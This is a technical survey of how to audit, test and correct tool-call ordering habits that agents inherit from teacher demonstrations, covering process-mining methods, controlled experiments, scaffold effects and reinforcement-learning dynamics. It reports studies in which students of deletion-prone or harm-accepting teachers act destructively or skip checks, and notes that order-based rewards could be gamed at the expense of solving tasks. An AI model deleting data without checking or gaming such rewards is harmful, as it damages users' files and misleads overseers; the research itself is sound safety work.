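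Testing many pairs of action types for a preferred order will produce false alarms. Twenty action types form 190 pairs, and a 5% significance threshold would flag about 10 of them even if the agent had no ordering preferences. An auditor can use a stricter threshold, or search half the prompts for unusual orders and test those orders on the other half.

### Graphs, n-grams and automata

The statistics above work best when the auditor already suspects a particular habit. Other methods can find patterns nobody thought to look for, but each loses some information about order.

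A directly-follows graph has a node for each type of action and an arrow from one type to another if the second ever came right after the first. If the arrows are labeled with frequencies, the graph contains the same information as a transition matrix. Liu and Li built one from 49,831 successful trajectories, with 4,988 tools and 39,034 arrows. In their main example, agents that had listed the currencies a converter supports went on to convert an amount 78% of the time.

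Liu and Li say that an agent must list the currencies first, but the 78% doesn't show this. A better test would be how often agents converted an amount without listing the currencies. An agent that already knows the codes for dollars and euros might be able to skip the list, which would make the order a common habit and not a requirement. Liu and Li do caution that an arrow doesn't prove data passed from one call to the next.

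A directly-follows graph also loses everything beyond neighboring calls. Consider two small datasets, each with two runs:

| Dataset | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| X | list, inspect, move, delete | list, move |
| Y | list, inspect, move | list, move, delete |

Both datasets produce the same graph with the same frequencies, so no calculation on the graph can distinguish them. But in X an inspection precedes the only deletion, while in Y the agent deletes without inspecting anything.

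Process miners also use the eventually-follows relation, which Pyrih and colleagues define as holding between any earlier activity and any later one in a run, however far apart. Precedence shares are based on this relation, which distinguishes X from Y but doesn't record what happened in between. It therefore can't show whether an agent inspects a file just before deleting it or at the start of a long run.

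Bouzenia and Pradel counted 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive actions) in 120 runs of three coding agents. Failed runs often contained repeated attempts at a fix with no other steps in between, while successful runs alternated more between exploring, fixing and testing. The agents are old (one ran on GPT-3.5), and Bouzenia and Pradel do not claim that these patterns caused the failures.

N-grams preserve local order exactly, but the number of possible patterns grows quickly with their length. Eight categories allow 4,096 4-grams, while the 120 runs contained only 2,822 steps. Most patterns must therefore be absent or rare, and a rare pattern is hard to distinguish from chance. A 4-gram also misses any routine in which the relevant calls are more than three steps apart.

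An automaton is a map of states, with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. Cho and colleagues first arrange all the runs in a tree, where runs share a path until their actions differ. The tree preserves every order but can't represent a run that isn't in the data. They then merge all states that the agent reached by the same action. If the agent searches, edits and searches again, the states after the two searches become one. Merging reduces each of the twelve datasets to an automaton with between 7 and 43 states.

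After the merging, the automaton tracks only the last action, so it is equivalent to a directly-follows graph and can't distinguish X from Y either. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions match those of a simple model based on pairs of actions. They also drop most transitions that occurred only once, which simplifies the automaton but could remove the only run in which an agent deleted a file without checking it.

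Other algorithms merge fewer states. K-Tails merges two states only if the same sequences of up to $k$ actions can follow them. In dataset X, it would keep the two moves separate because a deletion follows one move and the other ends the run. Alergia merges states if a statistical test finds that what follows them is similar enough. But Alergia needed up to six times as many states as Cho and colleagues' method. RPNI, which is designed to learn from both examples and counterexamples, produced tens of thousands of states on some datasets when it had no counterexamples. With so many states, each one has too few observations to estimate a preference reliably.

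### Searching for a specific order

Once an auditor suspects a habit, an exact search can find every instance. Oderinwale's tool, ProcGrep, searches trajectories the way a database query searches records. An auditor can use it to find runs in which an agent edited a file without first reading one, or read at least three files after a search. Because a query can specify a missing action, ProcGrep can detect skipped checks, which a precedence share cannot.

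Oderinwale compared these queries with language models that judged whether a run matched:

| Method | Average F1 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGrep | 1.000 | 1.1 microseconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.278 | 1.71 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.230 | 0.66 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.152 | 1.73 seconds |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.093 | 1.51 seconds |

ProcGrep scores 1.000 by definition, because Oderinwale used its matches as the correct answers. It would get the same score even if the normalization mislabeled an action and made those matches wrong. The comparison still suggests that these judges are a poor substitute for exact counting. Speed also matters for large datasets. At these rates, checking 100,000 runs one after another would take about a tenth of a second with ProcGrep and about two days with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

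Oderinwale also used such rules to score how agents work. One of them, at least two searches or reads before the first edit, is behind the sharp difference in SWE-agent between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and the four earlier models. Another penalizes an agent that neither searches nor reads before editing. All six models are old by now:

| Model | Searched or read at least twice before editing | Did neither before editing |
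|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 0% |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrations could differ greatly depending on which teacher a developer chooses from this list. In most recordings from GPT-4, the agent would edit without looking first, while in recordings from Claude 4 it would never do so.

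These scores describe a model in a particular scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied the first rule in 36% of its runs here, but in 100% of its runs in Agentless, which has fixed steps.

Such rules may also depend on how the tool calls were normalized. According to another of Oderinwale's rules, Claude 4 never ran a test within five steps of an edit, although it solved 59% of its tasks, more than any other agent in the main comparison. It may have skipped the tests. But the newer Claude models did much of their work through general shell commands, and the normalization may not have recognized some of these as tests. An auditor would have to read some of the runs to find out.

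### Reading the unusual runs

Good tools make this reading much easier. Jyu and colleagues asked five people to find runs with certain features, such as a command that the agent repeated at least 20 times. The participants answered 8% of the questions correctly with a plain command-line viewer and 84% with a viewer that draws each run as a graph. They always used the graph viewer second, and many of the questions suited it, so its true advantage is probably smaller.

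The main thing to check for an ordering habit is whether the earlier call affected the later one. El Yadouni and Li have a label for calls whose output has no visible effect on a later argument, a decision or the final answer. Many such calls before deletions would suggest that the teacher routinely does a lookup first, whatever it returns. Text matching alone can't show that a call had no effect, since an agent may delete a file because of its age without ever writing the date.

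Whoever reads the unusual runs should also read some ordinary ones. If the unusual runs all come from one kind of task, their order of tool calls may suit that task. Comparing them with ordinary runs of the same kind of task would show whether the teacher ever uses a different order.

Even a thorough audit covers only the order visible in the demonstrations. It can't rule out a habit that passes through wording or other subtle signals, as in the experiments with deletion-prone teacher models. When several rules fit the demonstrations, the audit also can't show which one a student model will learn.

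## Testing a trained agent for an ordering habit

Two students can learn different rules from the same demonstrations, so a developer has to test the trained student to find out which rule it learned. A test alone doesn't show where a habit came from. A student that checks the weather before the train times may have learned this order from its demonstrations, or its base model may already have had the habit. To attribute the order to the demonstrations, the developer has to train students on demonstrations that differ only in order.

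### An experiment that changes only the order

Suppose a travel agent looks up a booking, checks the weather and the train times, and then replies to the user. The booking has to come first because it contains the city and date that the other two calls need. Those two calls can come in either order. A developer could make two sets of recordings from the same 500 tasks:

| Corpus | Order in every run |
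|---|---|
| W | booking, weather, trains, reply |
| T | booking, trains, weather, reply |

The two corpora contain the same calls, arguments, results and replies, in runs of equal length. The developer trains one group of students on W and another on T, starting from the same base model. If the W students on new tasks check the weather before the trains more often than the T students do, the order of the calls in the recordings must be the cause.

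This design rules out most of the explanations that complicated earlier experiments. Both groups see each tool equally often, filtering removed no more tasks from one corpus than from the other, and neither corpus has shorter runs that might teach the agent to rush. Any general effect of fine-tuning applies to both groups. The comparison is even stricter than one with a format-matched control, whose teacher learned to choose different actions.

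Because every run starts with the booking, the two corpora also have the same first-action rates. A W student might still prefer the weather tool and use it as soon as it can, rather than having learned an order. The developer can check this with tasks where the agent can make only one of the two calls. If the W students choose the weather tool more often than the other group on these tasks too, they have learned at least some preference for it. If the groups differ only when they make both calls, they have probably learned an order.

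A third group, trained on an even mixture of W and T, would show how far and in which direction each corpus shifts the agents trained on it.

### Keeping results and reasoning consistent

When the developer swaps two calls, each result has to move with its call. Otherwise, a request for the weather would return a train timetable. When Zhang and colleagues paired commands with terminal output from other recordings, the student model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. Output that was obviously unrelated to the commands did not cause a similar drop. Their student models also learned to predict the output, so the drop might be smaller in ordinary behavioral cloning.

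Even when each result is paired with the right call, it can contain traces of the original order, such as a timestamp or the number of requests left in a quota. It is safer to run both orders in fresh copies of the environment and record what the tools return. If the two runs end differently, the order matters to the outcome and the task doesn't belong in the experiment.

The agent's reasoning also has to fit the order of the calls. "The weather looks fine, so now I'll check the trains" makes no sense if the trains come first. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that disjointed recordings can badly affect an agent trained on them. They removed or merged steps in 6,196 recordings of an agent answering questions about images, according to which later steps depended on them. Their loosest merging rule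 put several unrelated thoughts and tool results into one step. Agents trained on these recordings reached the limit of 128 rounds two to three times as often as agents trained on recordings made with a stricter rule, which merged only interchangeable steps. Rewriting the merged thoughts into a coherent passage largely closed this gap.

But if the developer rewrote only corpus T, the corpora would also differ in style, and Tang and Yen found that a rewriting model can add its own bias. One solution is to give each call a short thought about that call alone, such as "I need the train times", so that the thought can move with the call. *PRIOR* (2026) made a similarly narrow change to a different feature, cutting the reasoning before each tool call to about half its length and leaving the questions, calls, arguments, results and final answers unchanged.

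### The closest published studies

A limited literature search found no study that trained agents on two corpora differing only in the order of tool calls that could be made in any sequence, though several studies come close.

*SynthAgent* (2025) cleans up recordings of web agents before training. It can swap neighboring steps that don't affect each other, such as opening a filter and setting a sort order. But it also deletes redundant steps and discards noisy runs, so a change in the trained agent could come from any of these edits.

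*AgentLTL* (2026), which checks agents' calls against formal rules, added an independent call to the beginning of some training examples and to the end of others. It mixed both kinds in one corpus of 300 examples to discourage students from memorizing a fixed sequence. Training separate students on each kind would come close to testing the effect of order alone. The experimenter would first have to match the arguments, because the added call takes a four-digit number at the beginning and a five-digit number at the end.

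Work on written reasoning suggests that many recordings may be unusable. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) found that models learned more from steps reordered to preserve the dependencies between them than from steps reordered at random. In one of its datasets, about half of the examples allowed almost no reordering.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) shuffled the middle steps of example runs in a model's prompt. The model did about as well as with the originals, even though the shuffled runs no longer made sense as plans. The study used prompting rather than training, but it shows why an experiment on order can't rely on success rates. Two groups of student models could solve the same number of tasks and still work in different orders.

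### Four kinds of test task

A useful test suite needs tasks on which a habit would have different consequences:

| Kind of task | Example | Sign of a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The user wants the weather and the train times | The order matches the student's training corpus |
| Trained order is wrong | The user wants the forecast for the hour the train arrives | A W student requests the forecast before it knows the hour |
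| Inspection gives a reason to stop | A lookup shows that someone opened the file yesterday | The student deletes the file anyway |
| Explicit instruction | The user asks for the train times first | A W student still starts with the weather |

Ambiguous tasks show whether the agent has an ordering habit. Tasks on which the trained order is wrong show how much that habit can hurt performance. Each of these tasks needs a matching task on which the trained order works, because otherwise the agent could fail just because the task is hard.

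In a comparable test, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to favor reversible actions, such as archiving, and gave its students tasks that required deletion. The students chose the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. A trained preference can therefore persist even when the task requires a different action. The filter had removed only destructive actions, so the students may have learned this preference by ordinary imitation.

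When a lookup can reveal a reason to stop, the developer can test the student on pairs of tasks that differ only in what the lookup returns, such as whether a file is old or recent. If the student deletes old and recent files equally often after the lookup, the lookup is only a routine and its result doesn't affect the student's decision. The developer should also report how often the student does the lookup, because a student that never does it would also delete both kinds of file equally often.

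Corpora W and T can't teach anything about inspection before deletion, and one can't usefully reverse "look, then delete". But a cleanup agent with two files can follow either of these orders:

- inspect `a`, inspect `b`, delete `a`, delete `b`
- inspect `a`, delete `a`, inspect `b`, delete `b`

When both files are abandoned, the order of inspecting and deleting them doesn't matter, so these runs could form another pair of corpora. At test time, the lookup of `b` could show that `b` is a backup that nobody can restore without `a`. An agent that inspects both files before deleting either can still stop at that point, but one that has learned to inspect and delete each file in turn has already deleted `a`.

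A tester can check whether a user can override the habit by explicitly asking for a specific order. *ESI* (2026) tested whether a robot would follow a requested order when placing digits on four pads to form 8720. The scene and target stayed the same, but the instructions asked for three different orders, including left to right and right to left. The researchers checked the order on video and scored completion separately. The robot followed the requested orders, though each agent had only three runs. A language model broke the request into smaller instructions for the robot's controller, so the test doesn't show that the controller could override an order it had learned.

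Dang and colleagues found that prohibitions mostly worked. On 20 tasks that forbade destruction, students acted destructively 0% to 3% of the time in all but one condition, where the rate was 14.1%. An agent might likewise follow an ordering habit strongly on vague tasks but drop it when directly asked to use a different order.

### Probabilities, sampled runs and final states

The most sensitive measurement is the probability the student gives to each tool name at a fixed point in a run. It can reveal a rise from 1% to 4%, which would be hard to see in 100 sampled runs. The developer needs the probability of the whole name, because names like `get_weather` and `get_trains` begin the same way. If the student writes a thought before each call, the developer also has to sample many thoughts and average the probabilities.

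The probability of the next tool measures a choice and not yet an order. Suppose that, after the booking, a student calls the weather next with probability 0.6 and the trains next with probability 0.3. After the weather it goes on to the trains 90% of the time, but after the trains it goes on to the weather only half the time. If it makes no other calls in between, the precedence share of weather before trains is

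$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.78$$

The student starts with the weather call in 60% of all runs, and the weather call comes first in 78% of the runs that contain both calls. The student skips at least one of the two calls in 31% of runs, which neither figure shows.

Sampled runs show all of this directly, including how the student reacts to real results and errors. They are also the only practical way to study later calls, because there are soon too many possible histories to check one by one. However, the estimates are noisy. With 100 independent runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

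Rates from sampled runs can also cover different tasks for different agents. On Terminal-Bench, Dang and colleagues counted how often an agent's first permission command gave everyone full access. Their student completed 86 tasks but used a permission command on only 26 of them, and the first one gave everyone full access on 2 of those 26. The original model used a permission command on all 85 tasks it completed.

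The final state of the environment shows whether the habit did any harm. It can't reveal a free order, because both orders lead to the same state by definition. It also adds together everything the agent did during the run, as Dang and colleagues' results with executed calls show:

| Agent (8 billion parameters) | Destructive action first | Run ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
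| Format-matched control student | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control student chose destruction first only slightly more often than the original model, but its runs ended in destruction almost twice as often. An evaluator who recorded only first actions would have missed this difference.

### Changing the test conditions

A habit may depend on details of the test that look irrelevant. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt, the conversation format and how much earlier reasoning the model sees. A developer should keep these settings the same for both groups of students, then change one at a time to see whether the difference between the groups remains.

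The order of the tool menu is especially important. If the menu in the recordings always lists the weather before the trains, a W student may have learned to work down the menu. Reversing the menu at test time would expose this. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, normally lists tools alphabetically. Shuffling them made little difference on tasks where tools help, but a considerable one on the others. In an alphabetical menu, `delete_file` comes before `stat_file`, so an agent that favors tools near the top could appear hasty. *TxAgent* (2025) varied the order of the tools while training a medical agent so that the agent would not rely on it.

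Renaming the tools shows whether the agent has learned a sequence of names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced tool names in 16 environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols, without changing the tools' descriptions or behavior. On a shopping task, the score of AgentLM-14B, a model trained on demonstrations, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with one set of new names and to 3.1 with the other. GPT-3.5's score rose slightly with both. The effect varied by environment, and AgentLM-14B's score did not fall on a database task.

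If renaming makes a student fail this badly, the order of its remaining calls is weak evidence about its habits. Its failed calls may be more informative. Gu and colleagues saw trained agents keep trying the old names. If a W student did this in the old order, it would clearly be repeating a memorized sequence.

A low temperature can turn a mild preference into a fixed order, so the developer should test at temperature 1 as well as at the setting users will get.

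The test should also vary what a lookup uses up, since free lookups removed most of the apparent bias in Dang and colleagues' control students. A lookup might be free, use up one of a few remaining turns, or cost the user money. An agent may have good reason to skip a lookup that isn't free, so the evidence for a learned habit is a difference between the two groups under the same lookup conditions. The number of alternatives should stay fixed too, since the original model in Dang and colleagues' study chose deletion first 77.2% of the time with one harmless alternative and 1.2% with the full menu.

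### How many students to train

The experiment compares groups of students, so its sample size is the number of students and not the number of test runs. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of students per group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between students trained with different seeds, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to a two-sided 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 points in both groups and a difference of 20 points,

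$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 25^2}{20^2} \approx 24.5$$

The developer therefore needs about 25 training seeds per group, or 50 students in all. With three students per group, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 57 points, which is an underestimate for such small groups.

The required number changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Standard deviation between students | To detect 10 points | To detect 20 points |
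|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 per group | 4 per group |
| 15 points | 36 per group | 9 per group |
| 25 points | 98 per group | 25 per group |

The smallest groups in the table need another student or two, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known.

The standard deviation of 25 points comes from Dang and colleagues' three main deletion students. If the students' rates were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 13 points to a value too large to be possible for percentages. In the paper's other teacher–student pairings, the standard deviation was between 7.5 and 19.0 points. Nobody knows how much an order habit varies between students, so it would be worthwhile to run a pilot with perhaps ten students per group before choosing the final number of students.

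Pairing the students could reduce the number that need to be trained. The developer would train one W student and one T student with the same seed, on the same tasks in the same sequence, and analyze the difference within each pair. If the two students' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 13 pairs would be enough. Each pair should get a new set of tasks and recordings, since otherwise the result might hold only for one dataset.

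Many laboratories have enough computing power to train even 50 small student models. Each of Dang and colleagues' experiments took up to six hours on one A100 graphics processor, so 50 would take at most 300 processor-hours.

With many students, the developer can also check whether each one's order is stable. Zhao and colleagues split each model's runs on a task into two random halves and kept a behavioral measure only if the corrected correlation between the halves was at least 0.7. They also required differences between models to carry over to other types of task. An order that passed only the first check would be a habit specific to one type of task.

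Running many tests also produces false alarms. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measured these by splitting repeated runs of the same coding agent in two and comparing the halves as if they came from different agents. At least one of six measures appeared to differ in 30.5% of the splits, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. Splitting each trained agent's runs in the same way would show how often the order tests find a difference where there is none.

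### What the scaffold contributes

The same student may behave differently in another scaffold. Badertdinov and Golubev analyzed 143,209 runs by 125 agent configurations. To compare scaffolds, they gave the same models 110 Python tasks in a generic command-line scaffold and in one from the model's developer:

| Model and scaffold | Edits with the scaffold's own tool | Edits by Python script | Reads with the scaffold's own tool |
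|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic | 37.0% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.5, generic | 0.5% | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

A test of whether an agent reads a file before editing it would miss nearly all of Claude's reads in the generic scaffold, and all of GPT-5.5's in both scaffolds, if it counted only calls to the scaffold's own reading tool. Sorting shell commands by purpose helps but introduces errors. When a panel of six language models reached a consensus on an action's main purpose, Badertdinov and Golubev's program gave the same label 82.4% of the time.

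How often an agent checks its work can also change with reasoning effort, even when the model and scaffold stay the same. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest effort tested and 66.8% at the highest. A developer who tested W students at one effort setting and T students at another could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the demonstrations.

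The scaffold also matters when interpreting test results. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the models each appeared in six to eight scaffolds. When the model stayed the same, the scaffold explained 17% to 90% of the variation in the types of action measured. A scaffold here includes its prompts and tools, so the figures don't show which part was responsible.

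Within each combination, Ma and colleagues then asked whether runs with a certain behavior solved more tasks:

| Behavior | Combinations where it went with success | Combinations where it went with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring before the first edit | 26 | 12 |
| Testing after an edit | 50 | 33 |
| Having fewer errors | 47 | 48 |

Some of the disagreement is probably real, even though random signs would also produce a split like 47 to 48 if errors had no relation to success. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 69% of the variation in this effect was not sampling noise. For the two ordering patterns, the estimates are 57% for exploring first and 75% for testing afterwards.

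The scaffold may not have caused these reversals. For all three behaviors, scaffold labels explained no more of the variation than randomly shuffled labels could. Model family explained more than chance only for testing after an edit. The combinations also solved different sets of tasks, and the agents could see the tests, which may have made running them less useful.

An evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent is better because it explores first or tests last. In the order experiment, each W student and its T counterpart should both run in one scaffold and then in a second. If the difference between them disappears in the second scaffold, its prompts or tools may be overriding what the students learned.

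## How later training and altered demonstrations change a habit

A developer who finds an unwanted ordering habit in a student can train the student further, change the demonstrations and start again, or have the scaffold enforce a different order. Most experiments with these methods concern related habits, such as whether an agent calls a tool at all.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

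Many agents first imitate a teacher and then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *PRIOR* tested how this second stage affects a habit of calling tools. The researchers made three sets of 2,000 demonstrations each for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can zoom in or run Python code. Every set included the same 500 demonstrations without tools. Each of the other 1,500 used one tool call in the Low set, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. The sets had about the same total length.

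All three students then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Used a tool before | Used a tool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 47.4% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| High | 43.5% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 5.4% |

The students ended up about equally accurate but with very different habits, which a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed. Reinforcement learning had made the High student much less likely to use tools, but when it did use them, it still averaged 6.3 calls per question, compared with 5.6 before.

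The likely reason is that tools were hurting the High student. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 63.5% without tools, 20 points more than with them. The Low student's scores with and without tools differed by only 0.3 points.

### An equation for the share of a habit

*PRIOR* explains the divergence with an idealized equation. For a given question, let $I$ be the share of runs that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those runs, and $D$ the accuracy of the runs without tools. As training time $t$ passes,

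$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

Tool use becomes more common if it leads to correct answers more often than answering directly does, and less common if it does so less often. If a fraction $I$ of runs use tools, with accuracy $C$, and the rest answer directly, with accuracy $D$, the average accuracy is $A = IC + (1-I)D$. The derivation assumes that each run's probability grows at the rate $R - A$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total probability of tool-using runs then grows at the rate $C - A$, which equals $(1-I)(C-D)$.

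The equation also assumes that the set of possible runs is fixed and finite, and that training can change the probability of each run separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every run and every question, so learning on one question affects its runs on others. The equation leaves out sampling noise and only approximates the training method the researchers used.

One of their longer experiments shows the limits of these assumptions. A student trained on a subset of the High demonstrations used tools on 58% of questions at the start, 3% after 16 updates and 19% after 64. Under the equation, tool use on a single question can only rise steadily or fall steadily, because $C$ and $D$ follow the same growth curve and can't cross. An average over many questions could dip and recover, but a dip this deep suggests that the questions influenced one another.

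### Applying the equation to two orders

The algebra requires only that runs fall into two groups, so it should also apply when the groups differ in the order of their calls. This is an inference, because *PRIOR* varied the number of calls and the reasoning before them but not their order.

Suppose $I$ is the share of runs in which a travel agent checks the weather before the trains. If both orders succeed equally often, $C - D$ is zero and $I$ stays at its value after imitation, however long the later training lasts. In practice $I$ may drift, because each update uses a limited sample of runs.

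An order that succeeds more often should spread. Suppose a cleanup student looks files up before deleting in 70% of runs and always succeeds when it does, while immediate deletion succeeds 80% of the time. The share of runs with a lookup then starts to grow at a rate of

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.042$$

per unit of training time. How far it grows depends on whether the student can learn to avoid the failures without looking. If it practices on the same folder again and again, it can memorize which file is safe to delete. Immediate deletion then becomes just as successful, and the growth stops. In the idealized equation, the final share is about 74%, the same as after a single round of filtering by success.

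If every task has a new folder, the student can't memorize the answer. Deleting without looking first keeps failing a fifth of the time, so the share of lookups keeps climbing toward 100%. Reinforcement learning should therefore favor checking more strongly when the practice tasks vary.

### The reasoning before a call

The High demonstrations in *PRIOR* also had less reasoning before each call than the Low ones, with an average of 161 tokens compared with 623. To test whether this mattered, the researchers kept only the High demonstrations with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the original text, and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random subset with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.4%, so the mix of examples probably accounts for more than half of the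 gain.

The filtered demonstrations also seem to have changed what the student did with the results of its calls. A language model judged whether the student correctly used the output of code that had run successfully. The student with filtered demonstrations did so 71% of the time on one mathematics benchmark and 84% on another, compared with 42% and 59% for the High student. The comparison is loose because the judged questions differed between the students, but it suggests that a student is more likely to act on a result if its demonstrations explained why the call was necessary. A cleanup student might similarly learn to treat a lookup as a real check if the teacher explained what it was checking for.

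### Correcting a student after distillation

Reinforcement learning that rewards task success doesn't penalize a habit that has no effect on success, so a developer may need to train against the habit directly. Tang and Yen tried this on students of their harm-accepting teacher and compared them with students of the unmodified teacher.

They tested three corrections. Supervised safety tuning had the students imitate answers from a public safety dataset. Generic preference optimization used the same prompts, but gave the students a better and a worse answer to each and trained them to favor the better one. A targeted version used pairs that resembled the test, in which an agent chooses between its goal and avoiding harm. The table shows how often each student avoided harm:

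| Student and teacher | No correction | Supervised tuning | Generic preferences | Targeted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmodified teacher | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite, unmodified teacher | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Supervised tuning made every student worse. It also lowered their accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 27 points and raised their compliance with a set of harmful requests from at most 21% to at least 60%. The damage seems to come from one particular recipe, so it doesn't show that supervised correction always fails. The tuning nearly eliminated the difference between the two Qwen students, but only because both now accepted harm almost every time. Making two students alike is therefore not enough to show that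 a correction worked.

Both kinds of preference optimization made all four students avoid harm more often, but neither eliminated the gap between students of different teachers. Generic preferences reduced the gap from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. The two Qwen students improved by similar amounts, so most of the gap between them remained. If Tang and Yen had compared the harm-accepting teacher's student only with its own earlier score, the correction would have looked more successful than it was.

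The correction also spread to cases where it wasn't needed. In control tasks that put only property at risk, generic preferences made the Granite students choose the practical option less often. The rate fell from 86% to 69% for the unmodified teacher's student and from 93% to 75% for the other student. The targeted version caused a smaller drop. An agent that has learned to check files before deleting them could similarly start making unnecessary checks.

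These tests measure a choice between two options, not an order of actions, but they give some reason to expect that later training would also weaken an inherited ordering habit without eliminating it.

### Showing more than one order

A developer can also change the demonstrations and train a new student. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's made the student avoid harm more often, with no significant change in accuracy. A developer could similarly change an ordering habit by including demonstrations that use other orders. Imitation tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so an even mixture of orders should produce a student with little preference among them.

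Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTool*, describe such a method for training models to call functions quickly. In their example, they split a request to turn on a phone's flashlight and show the nearest bookstore on a map into two training examples. Each has one call as its target and may list calls already made. One lists the flashlight call and has the map call as its target, and the other reverses the two. A student trained on both therefore has examples of either call coming first.

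The printed algorithm, however, shuffles only the calls that came before the requested one in the original data. The flashlight call therefore always appears with nothing before it, and the map call always follows the flashlight. With three calls, the student would see the first two in either order before the third, but would still learn to make all three in the original sequence. Anyone who adopts this method should follow the illustration, not the printed algorithm.

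Shi and colleagues take their model's good accuracy as a sign that it doesn't depend on order, but a model that always used the same order could be just as accurate. Their ablation experiments, which change one part of a method at a time, varied the training data and the capacity of the added parameters but not the shuffling, so the effect of shuffling on an agent's order of calls is untested.

Full shuffling would show the student many more situations. For the travel agent with three independent calls, recordings of all six orders would contain ten histories after which the student must choose a call (one with no calls made, three with one call and six with two), instead of the three that a single order provides. The developer would have to avoid shuffling forced orders, and also optional checks such as looking up a file before deleting it, because shuffling those checks would teach the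 student to delete first.

### Predicting actions out of order

A robotics experiment offers stronger evidence that varying the order in training can help, though it didn't vary the order in which the robot acted. In *PERMVLA*, Chen, Rui and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts a robot's next 16 actions from camera images and an instruction. Such models usually learn to predict each action from the ones before it. For a quarter of the training objective, Chen and colleagues revealed the actions in random orders, so the model might have to predict the fifth action from the first, ninth and twelfth. When controlling the robot, the model still predicted and carried out the actions in chronological order.

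The model completed 71.7% of simulated tasks, compared with 62.6% for a control given ordinary training. A second control, given extra ordinary training to match the computation, completed 62.2%. About 70% of the gain over the first control came from one group of long tasks, where success rose from 6.4% to 32.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used only one training seed and the two controls differed by more than 22 points on another group of tasks.

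Chen and colleagues suggest that random orders stop the model from relying too much on the most recent actions. This makes the method more relevant to copycat behavior than to a preference between two valid orders. A tool-using agent could train on a similar exercise, such as filling in a missing call from the calls around it, but the robotics result only suggests this possibility.

### Making the result of a check matter

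To teach an agent to use what a lookup returns, the demonstrations need to include cases where the result changes the next step, such as when the lookup shows that a file was opened recently. Shuffling the order of the tool calls can't teach this. For tool-using agents, this remedy is still a proposal based on the mathematics of the loss.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken the habit of checking before deleting, depending on how often the check prevents a failure. Suppose immediate deletion fails only when a file is still in use, and a lookup always prevents the failure. If 5% of tasks contain such a file, runs with a lookup succeed 5 percentage points more often, so training should make the habit more common. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for success and subtracts 0.02 for each extra call, the lookup raises the average reward only when more than 2% of tasks contain a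 file in use. Below that, training would push the student to stop checking.

### Rewarding an order

A developer could also reward the order of tool calls directly. Oderinwale proposed a scoring scheme for coding agents that gives 0.10 points for at least two searches or reads before the first edit and 0.25 for running a test within five steps of an edit. It subtracts 0.15 for five edits in a row. Oderinwale applied the scheme to existing runs but did not train a model with it.

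Training on this score could reward a tidy procedure at the expense of solving the task. Claude 4 had the highest success rate, 59%, but came eighth of nine agents with a score of 0.345 out of a possible 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Agentless scaffold came first with 0.600, although it solved only 41% of the tasks. Oderinwale describes the point values as relatively arbitrary.

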